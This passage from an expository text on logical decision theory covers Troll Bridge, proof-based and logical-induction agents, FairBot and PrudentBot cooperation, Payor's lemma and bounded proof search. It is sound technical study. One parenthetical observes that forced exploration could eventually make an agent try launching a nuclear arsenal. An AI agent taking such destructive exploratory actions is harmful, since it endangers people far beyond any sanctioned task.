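The agent that checks crossing first crosses only at level 0. Every □ statement holds there, so its first check, "cross → 10", succeeds. But □⊥ also holds, so the bridge blows up. At level 1 this is a counterexample to "cross → 10". The agent has not yet stayed at any level, so "stay → 10" is vacuously true and it stays. From level 2 upward, staying at level 1 is a counterexample to "stay → 10". The first check to succeed is then "stay → 0", so the agent stays.

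The other agent begins with "stay → 10", which succeeds at level 0, so it stays there and gets 0. At level 1 this claim fails. The next claim, "cross → 10", is vacuously true because the agent did not cross at level 0. So it crosses, and since □⊥ is false at level 1, it gets 10. It also crosses and gets 10 at every later level, because "cross → 10" remains true.

For the first agent, C is equivalent to □⊥: it crosses exactly if PA is inconsistent. For the second, C is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

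When the agent checks staying first, line 4 of the argument fails. A proof that crossing yields 10 no longer guarantees that the agent crosses, because the agent may already have stopped at "stay → 10", as it does at level 0. Without line 4 we can't derive line 5, and without line 5 we can't derive the marked premise, line 6. Level 1 is the counterexample to line 6. The agent crosses there, and X is vacuously provable because the agent stayed at level 0, but □⊥ is false.

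In the comments, Demski sketched an argument meant to cover agents that check their actions in an unspecified order, and concluded that PA would still have to be inconsistent. For the agent that checks staying first, the same reasoning yields only □□⊥, that PA *proves* itself inconsistent, which is weaker and does not set off the troll.

The second agent crosses without PA proving that PA is consistent. PA only has to prove that *if* this agent crosses, PA is consistent. This qualifies Demski's remark that it is unsurprising when a proof-based agent stays, since such an agent cannot know that its own logic is consistent.

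### Stronger theories and stronger trolls

The agent's action appears only outside □ here, so the problem is provably extensional and the optimality theorem applies. The world contains a single □ statement, □⊥, so PA+1 should be strong enough. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 ignores level 0. If it checks crossing first, it crosses at levels 0 and 1 because it has nothing to check. The bridge holds at level 1, so at every higher level the agent can prove that crossing yields 10. It therefore crosses at every level.

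Suppose the troll instead blows up the bridge if PA+1 is inconsistent. This condition, □□⊥, holds at levels 0 and 1. The agent in PA+1 again crosses at both levels, but this time it gets −10 at level 1. At level 2, "cross → 10" therefore has a counterexample and "stay → 10" is vacuously true, so the agent stays there and at every higher level, as in the original problem but one level up.

Suppose the agent uses PA+n and the troll tests PA+m. An agent that checks crossing first ends up crossing if n is greater than m, while one that checks staying first ends up crossing if n is at least m. Checking staying first therefore only lowers the n required for crossing by one. Against a troll that tests PA+1, the agent in PA that checks staying first crosses at level 1, gets −10, and stays from level 2 upward.

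This supports Demski's answer to a reader who complained that the argument depends too much on the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski thought the troll could be adapted to each change. He gave the example of a troll that also attacks if the agent crosses by default, though he had not checked the proof in detail.

### Is the agent wrong about the bridge?

Proof-based UDT treats "PA proves that if I do a, the outcome is u" as its version of "if I did a, u would follow". With the same bridge, troll and PA, an agent using one search order proves that crossing would be fatal, while an agent using the other proves that it would be safe. This is awkward for the proof-based reading, because search order should make no difference if the conditional describes what crossing does to the bridge.

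Demski calls the first agent's reasoning crazy. The agent is certain of disaster when it should at most be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He compares it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four. The player thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. But the player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

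Several readers defended the agent. One restated the proof in a way that sounds sensible: an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that its own theory is consistent, but only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. The same reader questioned the chess example, arguing that someone whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made some weak moves, has good reason to avoid positions that require skill. Demski conceded this but still objected to circular reasoning, in which the move looks foolish only because of the later mistakes, and the player expects those mistakes only because the move looks foolish. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning was reasonable rather than circular in this way.

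Circularity alone does not seem to be the problem. A defender suggested a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. The statement that this bridge is safe is Henkin's sentence again, so PA proves it, and an agent is right to cross.

A third position is that the agent's conditional is correct but the agent shouldn't use it to decide. Anyone who knows the first agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. While it is choosing, the agent should consider only what its action brings about. This seems the best account of the case, because C is equivalent to □⊥ for that agent, so the inference is sound, but anyone who could choose the agent's code would still want it to cross.

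Eisenstat had reached a similar diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The proof infers from the action that the agent's proof search must have succeeded, which is reasoning from effect to cause because the search causes the action. Causal decision theory blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows into the action in a causal graph, but nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for logical facts. In their second paper on the subject, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for reasoning from logically impossible suppositions that would suit decision theory, and were not certain that a satisfactory general method exists.

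Demski compares this to evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make both the agent cross and the troll attack. Proof-based UDT adds "I cross" to its premises as though it had observed itself crossing, so it treats crossing as a symptom of inconsistency.

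### The same trap with probabilities

A proof-based agent cannot take a calculated risk, which partly excuses its decision to stay. One might expect that an agent that uses probabilities would cross if it is fairly confident that PA is consistent. With payoffs of 10 and −10, any chance of safety above one half should be enough.

Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It follows the probabilistic chicken rule, taking any action that has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they tie. If the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0, the troll now blows up the bridge.

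Let X be the statement that crossing leads to −10. Suppose PA proves X and the agent crosses. If P(cross) were positive, the expected payoff of crossing would be −10, which is worse than the 0 from staying, and the agent would have stayed. So it crossed because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. This gives □X → X, and Löb's theorem gives X. The agent is then certain that crossing leads to −10, so it stays.

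This argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile with a chance of safety of just over one in ten million. The agent would still refuse, because the proof has removed its uncertainty and so it never weighs the risk. Demski considers this an outright mistake, and it seems much harder to defend than the behavior of the proof-based agent.

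A reader suggested that a realistic agent, which has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, would cross. It might have a rule of thumb that puts the chance of safety at 99%. Demski answered that an uncertain agent still has to believe a proof when it finds one, and that this proof is short. The reader replied that Löb's theorem is about a theory with unlimited proofs, and does not automatically apply to what a limited search can find. Demski agreed that the argument then needs a bounded form of the theorem and further assumptions.

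Another suggestion was to let the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski doubted that it could stop at the right moment. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other beliefs are still poor. If it instead returns to its earlier beliefs, it may notice that it is now following a different line of thought and work out what it was trying to forget.

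### Learning by exploration

Letting the agent learn from experience does not solve the problem. Suppose it faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes picks an action at random, which researchers call exploration. Demski regards this as a relative of the chicken rule. Crossing at random also counts as a "dumb reason", so in this version the troll attacks whenever the agent crosses by exploring. The earlier argument still works, because an agent that has proved that crossing is bad crosses only by exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the troll destroys the bridge in either case.

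The most developed alternative to proof search is *logical induction*, the method behind the previous section's logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. In its market, simple programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a sentence is true, and a share's price serves as the sentence's probability. The method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. An agent can then choose the action with the highest expected payoff at these prices and occasionally explore.

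Demski claims that such an agent also fails eventually. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. He left out the proof of this claim, which he said was more complicated.

The 2018 post *passing troll bridge* had already examined several versions of logical induction on a bridge worth 1 if crossed, 0.5 if avoided and 0 if blown up. If probabilities jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably ends up staying. In the standard version, a trader who buys a sentence that already has a proof cannot lose, so the rules place no limit on its purchases. A small trader can wait for a proof that crossing is bad, bet the largest number it can name, and overwhelm all the other traders. The agent then stays. A proof about crossing therefore controls what the agent does, which is the link needed to apply Löb's theorem.

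To fix this, the post limits how many shares a trader can trade at once. A well-funded trader, the "enforcer", buys shares in a successful crossing whenever the price drops below 51 cents, and spends all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Since staying is worth only 0.5, the agent keeps crossing as long as the enforcer's money lasts. The money should last, because crossing nearly always succeeds and traders who bet against it lose on average. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer be enough to stop the agent, so the Löbian argument fails.

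This solution is not quite complete. It assumes that news of successful crossings arrives as readily as news of explosions, and it relies on an unproved result about gamblers with unequal funds. The new market is no longer a logical inductor in the strict sense, because some traders can exploit it, although the post claims that it keeps every good property proved in the original paper. The post calls the solution horribly hacky. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski finds the whole approach unprincipled, because every general rule about good beliefs favors responding fully to proofs, and here the agent does better only by not doing so.

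It is also possible to blame the problem. *Musings on Exploration*, by the same contributor, argues that a troll can punish almost any method of exploration. Experiments are how agents learn what causes what, so nobody should demand good results in a world that punishes experiments. (The post objects to forced exploration for a different reason: sooner or later, it makes an agent try launching a nuclear arsenal.)

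Demski accepts this for agents that learn by trial and error without logical reasoning. Such an agent crosses if it starts out with a high enough opinion of crossing. The agents in Troll Bridge refuse to cross no matter what they believed at the start, even though they could cross safely. So the charge of unfairness seems to apply more to the exploration version than to the original.

Using high probability in place of proof may offer a way around the problem. According to a comment under *Musings on Exploration*, Eisenstat noticed that Löb's theorem fails if □φ means "φ has probability at least 0.95". It fails because D2, the rule for chaining proofs, no longer holds. If φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.95, ψ may have a probability of only 0.90. This does not help the agents above, because they become certain of whatever they prove.

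### Other ways to suppose the impossible

If provable conditionals and conditional probabilities both give the wrong answer, the agent needs another account of what would follow from an action it does not take. Proof length was an early candidate, on the idea that an action's real consequences have short proofs. But Eisenstat also made a version of his counterexample in which the shorter proof supports the wrong conclusion. In this version, the agent searches only proofs up to length n, and PA proves both that action 1 leads to 0 and that it leads to 10. The proof that it leads to 0 is short, growing only logarithmically with n. The proof that it leads to 10 is longer than n, because the agent would take action 1 if it found that proof.

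*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried a modified measure of distance between axioms and statements, but an update at the top of the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this measure too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the idea into a variant of logical induction, using a generalized kind of probability that gives definite answers about impossible worlds. This solves the problem of definition, but it does not obviously help with Troll Bridge, which began as an argument against consequences based on proof length.

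*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic. It shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences, because the principles corresponding to D1, D2 and D3 then yield Löb's theorem. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. But D1, D2 and D3 are facts about proofs in PA, so a proof-based agent can escape them only by basing its choices on something other than what PA proves.

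Demski's 2021 proposal goes in that direction. He rejects what he calls the inferential theory, on which we find the consequences of an action by adding it to what we know. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) likewise presents Troll Bridge as a problem for agents that compute counterfactuals from conditionals. Demski's alternative is a *subjective* theory, on which an agent has separate beliefs of the form "if I did B, A would follow". The one basic axiom is that if the agent does B, A must really follow. Otherwise the agent can set these beliefs as freely as its prior probabilities, and a proof of B → A need not change them.

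This blocks the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "if the agent crosses, it does so without a good reason". Suppose the agent believes that crossing would yield 10. Even if it had a proof of X, it could keep this belief and cross because of it, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. So □X → X is not a theorem, Löb's theorem does not apply, and X is never proved. The troll could instead attack anyone whose counterfactual beliefs conflict with a proof, but then nobody could cross for an acceptable reason, and staying would no longer be a mistake.

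The drawback of so much freedom is that it allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski also argues that one can set up bets that an agent is certain to lose if its counterfactual beliefs differ from its conditional ones. He therefore wants the two kinds of belief to agree in every situation that actually arises and to differ only inside hypothetical reasoning, as they do at the bridge.

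He had no construction that achieves this, and a repeated Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. The small box holds 1, and the big box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. An agent that starts with causal beliefs takes one box as an experiment and gets 10. It now believes that it would have got 11 by taking both, and nothing corrects this belief because the agent did not take both. With ordinary conditional bets, the market would refund any bet on the action not taken, so traders could not profit from the mistaken belief. But ordinary conditional bets also respond to proofs, which brings back the Löbian argument. Demski suggests a new kind of bet that the market also refunds if the action is not taken, but that a proof of "if I cross, the bridge blows up" does not settle.

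## Cooperation between agents that prove things about each other

Löb's theorem leads an agent to reject a safe crossing in the Troll Bridge problem, but it can also make a good outcome provable. The best-known example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that read each other's source code before they choose. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

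### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest program that can cooperate safely compares its opponent's source code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described such programs in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz returned to the idea in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. He noted that if both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the opponent's program would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 1.

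Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. They call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable, but it cooperates with very few programs. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other, although neither would lose anything by cooperating. A list of approved programs would allow cooperation with more opponents, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

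A more flexible program could run its opponent's code and copy the result. But when two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns a result. Levine describes one remedy, which is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating its opponent, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. Another is to look for a proof about the opponent without running it.

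### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable, since in either case each program responds correctly to the other.

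Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate. If they are identical, the statement that they cooperate is again Henkin's sentence, but they also cooperate when their code differs. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two different implementations, let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Each line is a theorem of PA.

1. □B → A, from the code of FairBot₁.
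2. □A → B, from the code of FairBot₂.
3. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from lines 1 to 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both programs find the proofs they are looking for. Programs with a high enough limit on proof length cooperate in the same way.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects by default. If each program instead defected on finding a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperated by default, the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would prove that both defect.

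The two FairBots do not need to use the same theory. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom □⊥. These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, and PA alone proves that the two programs cooperate. However, the second program is not safe in general, because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and so gets 0.

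### PrudentBot and the check in PA+1

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and they illustrate it with the common cold. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus, in a sense, could have mutated and put its host in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing a full outbreak. The payoffs can form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates" by staying mild, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward it. Almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot, so a rule that rewards all of them is too generous.

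PrudentBot adds a second condition. It uses DefectBot, which always defects, to test whether the opponent's cooperation depends on anything:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C" and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The test has to use PA+1 because an opponent usually defects against DefectBot only when a search for a proof fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, a theory has to prove that this search fails, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where every □ statement holds, and defects from level 1 upward. PA+1 excludes level 0, so it proves that FairBot defects.

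If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and itself. Using PA+1 for both would not help. PrudentBot's search for proofs of cooperation would then succeed against DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, so PA+1 could no longer prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The theory used for the DefectBot test must be stronger than the theory used for the first condition. It can be much stronger, which lets PrudentBot recognize more partners at no extra risk.

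With the definition above, PA proves that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's second condition is therefore provably met against FairBot, leaving only the first. Each agent then cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other cooperates, as with two FairBots, so both cooperate. The same reasoning applies when PrudentBot meets itself.

The table shows the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent.

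| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs.

### What modal agents cannot achieve

All four programs in the table are *modal agents*. For such an agent X, there is a formula φ of GL, with every variable inside □, such that for every opponent Z

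[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]),

where Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents. X therefore responds only to what is provable about its opponent's behavior toward X and toward these others. An agent that refers to no others has rank 0, and an agent of rank k refers only to agents of lower rank, which prevents an infinite regress. FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1.

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot could not cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without checking how its opponent acts toward a third program. A rank-0 agent makes no such check, and if PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot cooperates with every program that PA proves to cooperate with it. Once PA proves that an agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with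 that agent, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. A rank-0 agent has no other information to tell the two apart.

An agent can do without the third program if it gives up cooperating with FairBot. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates but PA does not. This agent defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Two agents of this kind defect at level 0 and cooperate at every later level, so PA+1 proves that they cooperate and PA does not. FairBot needs a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against this agent.

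No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, since an opponent can cooperate with every program except that one. This is still true when all the programs are modal agents. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot and PrudentBot gets only 1.

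Barasz and colleagues identify two more obstacles. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that it cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that recognizes FairBot's exact code and cooperates with nothing else can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can, because modal agents respond only to behavior and JustBot behaves just like FairBot.

WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K, and afterwards cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every level from K on. A modal agent's action at level K depends on what happened at lower levels, where WaitFairBot acted just like DefectBot. If the agent defects against DefectBot at level K, it also defects against WaitFairBot at that level, and WaitFairBot never cooperates. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough.

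TrollBot and JustBot seem unlikely to arise by accident, and Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, though they have no precise version of this claim. They also say their results don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, since real players rarely have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code.

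### Modal UDT as a player

PrudentBot's code specifies which action counts as cooperation, so it works for only one kind of game. Modal UDT is a general procedure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it goes through the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it.

Modal UDT does well against the constant programs CooperateBot and DefectBot by defecting against both. PA proves that defecting yields 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, and the agent finds no better provable payoff. It also cooperates with another modal UDT agent whose code looks completely different, provided that both check actions and payoffs in the same order. The two agents then satisfy the same modal equations, so PA proves that they act alike. This reduces the game to play against an exact copy, and PA+2 proves that both cooperate.

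This result depends on the order of the search. Suppose that for each payoff, agent A checks cooperating first and agent B checks defecting first. Each agent defaults to the action it checks first.

| Level | A | B | Payoff for A | Payoff for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | D | C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and above | C | D | 0 | 3 |

By level 4, each agent has taken each action twice, with a different payoff each time. Neither agent can prove any payoff for either action, so both fall back on their defaults, and A gets 0. If both defaulted to defecting, each would get 1. The oracle agent with the chicken rule stopped with an error when it met an opponent with a different order of checks. Modal UDT returns an answer in the same situation, but A gets the worst possible outcome.

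A difference in theories can also hurt the agent with the stronger one. Suppose two agents both check cooperating first and defect by default, but one reasons in PA and the other in PA+1. From level 4 upward, the agent in PA can prove nothing, so it defects. The agent in PA+1 can prove only that cooperating yields 0, so it cooperates and gets 0.

Modal UDT does not reach mutual cooperation with FairBot either. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates, so this match is Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor and smaller payoffs. As in that problem, PA does not prove that the agent cooperates, so FairBot defects and modal UDT gets a payoff of at most 1. PrudentBot also defects against modal UDT, because its first condition for cooperating is the same as FairBot's.

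The agent would cooperate with FairBot if the payoff 3 were missing from its list and it checked cooperating first. It would then start by checking whether cooperating provably leads to 2. Both players cooperate at level 0, so this check succeeds at level 1 and at every level after that. With this shortened search, the agent gets the same payoffs as FairBot against all four programs in the table, including only 2 against CooperateBot. So modal UDT fails here because it looks for a way to exploit its opponent before it looks for a way to cooperate. PrudentBot also looks for opponents to exploit, but it uses a separate test that leaves its cooperation with FairBot provable in PA.

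### Games with more than one good outcome

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Other games have several outcomes that agents could aim for, and Löb's theorem can make any of them provable.

Suppose two programs, A and B, have to meet in the north or in the south. Meeting in the north gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 2, and meeting in the south gives A 2 and B 3. If they miss each other, both get 0. Each program goes north if PA proves that both go north, and south if PA proves that both go south. If it finds neither proof, it goes to the place it checked first.

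- If both check north first, PA proves "if PA proves that both go north, then both go north". By Löb's theorem, both go north.
- If both check south first, both go south for the same reason.
- If each program checks its own favorite first, A goes north and B goes south at level 0. Neither meeting is provable, so each goes to its favorite place and they miss each other.

Modal UDT, which takes the action it checks first as its default, gives the same three results. The payoffs and the theory are the same in all three cases, so the search order determines who gets the better deal, or whether there is a deal. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn every finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but do not help solve it. The problem gets harder with three players, since any two can team up to divide a prize at the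 third's expense.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies games in which each player submits a modal agent. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Ordinarily, each player can secure an even chance by choosing at random. But for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all. At each level, it takes the action that beats its opponent's action at the level below, and after some high level it stops changing its action. This works because a modal agent's behavior eventually settles. A player who picks a modal agent at random will still pick from some finite set with probability as close to 1 as desired, so the other player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like. The game therefore has no equilibrium, but it has one if the agents themselves can randomize.

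The same post also finds that reading each other's code lets players coordinate their actions as if they had watched the same coin toss, even when they pick their modal agents independently. One player chooses at random among agents whose behavior at low levels encodes a plan for everybody, and the other players' agents read the plan and follow it. However, a player may do better by submitting an agent that ignores the plan, so this coordination is not always stable.

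A commenter on the post called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with work on logical inductors. Some recent work on source-reading games does not use proofs at all. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers. In its simplest model, each player has a number θ, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own θ plus γ times the other player's θ. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to increase its own payoff. With the payoffs in this section, the paper's formula gives a threshold of γ = 0.5. Players who start with an even chance of cooperating at first move toward defection if γ is below the threshold and toward cooperation if it is above.

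### Payor's lemma

James Payor found another route to provable cooperation, with a shorter proof than Löb's theorem.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains Payor's lemma with a group of people, where x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. By the lemma, if the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy in this sense, then everyone cooperates.

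Suppose that PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. Each line is a theorem of PA.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the supposition.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. x, from line 4 and the supposition.

The proof uses D1 and D2, while Löb's proof also needs D3 and a special sentence from the diagonal lemma. A reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gave an even shorter argument in the levels picture. Suppose that x fails at some level. Since □(□x → x) implies x by assumption, □(□x → x) fails there too, so there is a lower level at which □x holds and x fails. The same reasoning applied to that level shows that x also fails at a still lower one, which contradicts □x without the argument having to reach level 0.

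In return, Payor's lemma requires a stronger premise. Lines 1 to 3 derive the premise of Löb's theorem, □x → x, from the premise of Payor's lemma. For provability in PA, however, the two premises are equivalent, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. Payor's lemma therefore proves nothing about PA that Löb's theorem could not. Its advantage is that it also works for some notions of belief that do not obey all the rules of provability.

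The agent in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* shows how close the two approaches are. It cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would make the opponent cooperate. With F for "this agent cooperates" and O for "the opponent cooperates", its formula is F ↔ □(□F → O). This seems to describe a new kind of fairness, but the agent is FairBot in disguise:

- If □O holds, then so does □(□F → O), and therefore F.
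- If F holds, then □(□F → O) holds. F is equivalent to a □ statement, so by D3 it implies □F and □□F. By D2, □□F and □(□F → O) give □O.

So F is equivalent to □O, which is FairBot's rule. The post's July 2026 follow-up, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, evidently reaches the same conclusion.

### Groups and probabilities

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies Payor's lemma to three agents whose theories all extend PA but may differ. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that each of the three theories proves E. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E. If all three theories prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate. This implication is the premise of Payor's lemma, so E is provable. The agents would also cooperate if each looked for a proof of E directly, but the proof would be longer. By Critch's count, the proof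 through Payor's lemma takes about 6 lines, and one that first proves Löb's theorem takes about 18.

A commenter on a later post compared this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and the lemma corresponds to the claim that the project gets its money if everyone signs. The commenter also warned that □x → x is desirable only if x is good. An agent is fatalistic if it makes a bad outcome happen because it has proved that the outcome will happen, as the agent that took 5 instead of 10 did.

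Real agents would rarely have proofs about each other, so it matters whether the argument survives uncertainty. Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, replaces □x with B(x), which means that x has a probability above some fixed number c between 0 and 1. He assumes two rules:

- If x is a theorem, the system proves that x has probability 1.
- If x → y is a theorem, the system proves that y is at least as probable as x.

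The first rule replaces D1. The second gives a weak form of D2: if x → y is a theorem, then so is B(x) → B(y). Full D2 fails for probabilities, as Eisenstat had noticed, so Löb's proof does not work for B. Payor's proof uses D2 only at line 2, where it is applied to the theorem x → (□x → x). The weak form is enough for that step, so the proof works with B in place of □.

This extends to groups whose members have different thresholds. Suppose they share the same probabilities, and let c be the highest threshold in the group. If each member cooperates whenever B(E) → E has a probability above that member's threshold, then B(B(E) → E) is enough to make everyone cooperate, so by the probabilistic lemma everyone does.

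The result depends on whether the two rules can hold for a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. The two rules are trivially consistent, since the system could give every sentence probability 1. Demski wanted to add the usual rule for adding probabilities and a rule that refutable sentences have probability 0, but he was not sure that the resulting system is consistent. Sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half" can make such systems inconsistent. He conjectured that some version of the lemma holds in many theories of self-referential probability, but called his theorem very limited evidence for this.

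In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski gives a practical reason for wanting such a version. If an agent is confident that two theories are both sound, it should hardly matter which one it uses, but the choice can decide whether cooperation based on Löb's theorem succeeds. The matches between modal UDT agents above are examples of this. But the cooperative strategies based on Payor's lemma presuppose a known game in which somebody has already defined "cooperate". Proof-based UDT determines which outcome to aim for, and Demski had not yet found a probabilistic procedure based on Payor's lemma that does the same.

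## Agents with a limit on proof length

The oracle agents and modal agents of the earlier sections depend on proofs of any length. A program on a real computer must eventually stop searching, so it can only consider proofs up to some length k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures this length in characters, because a proof with only a few lines can still contain a line too long for any computer to store.

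Let □ₖφ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k characters". A search for such a proof always ends, and PA can prove its result, even if the search fails, by following the run step by step. By contrast, PA generally cannot prove that an unlimited search fails. But a proof only helps an agent if it fits within the agent's own limit, so we have to ask how long a sentence's shortest proof is, as well as whether PA proves the sentence.

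### Two programs with opposite defaults

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
def DUPOC_k(X):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows "X(DUPOC_k) = C": return C
    return D

def CUPOD_k(X):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows "X(CUPOD_k) = D": return D
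    return C
```

DUPOC(k) is FairBot with a limit on proof length. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, like FairBot, and CUPOD(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

An agent's payoff can depend on its limit. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof, defects and gets 1.

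Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that DUPOC(k) finds a proof that DUPOC(k) finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit within k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what the two copies would do. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that neither copy would find a proof and both would defect.

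### The bounded Löb theorem

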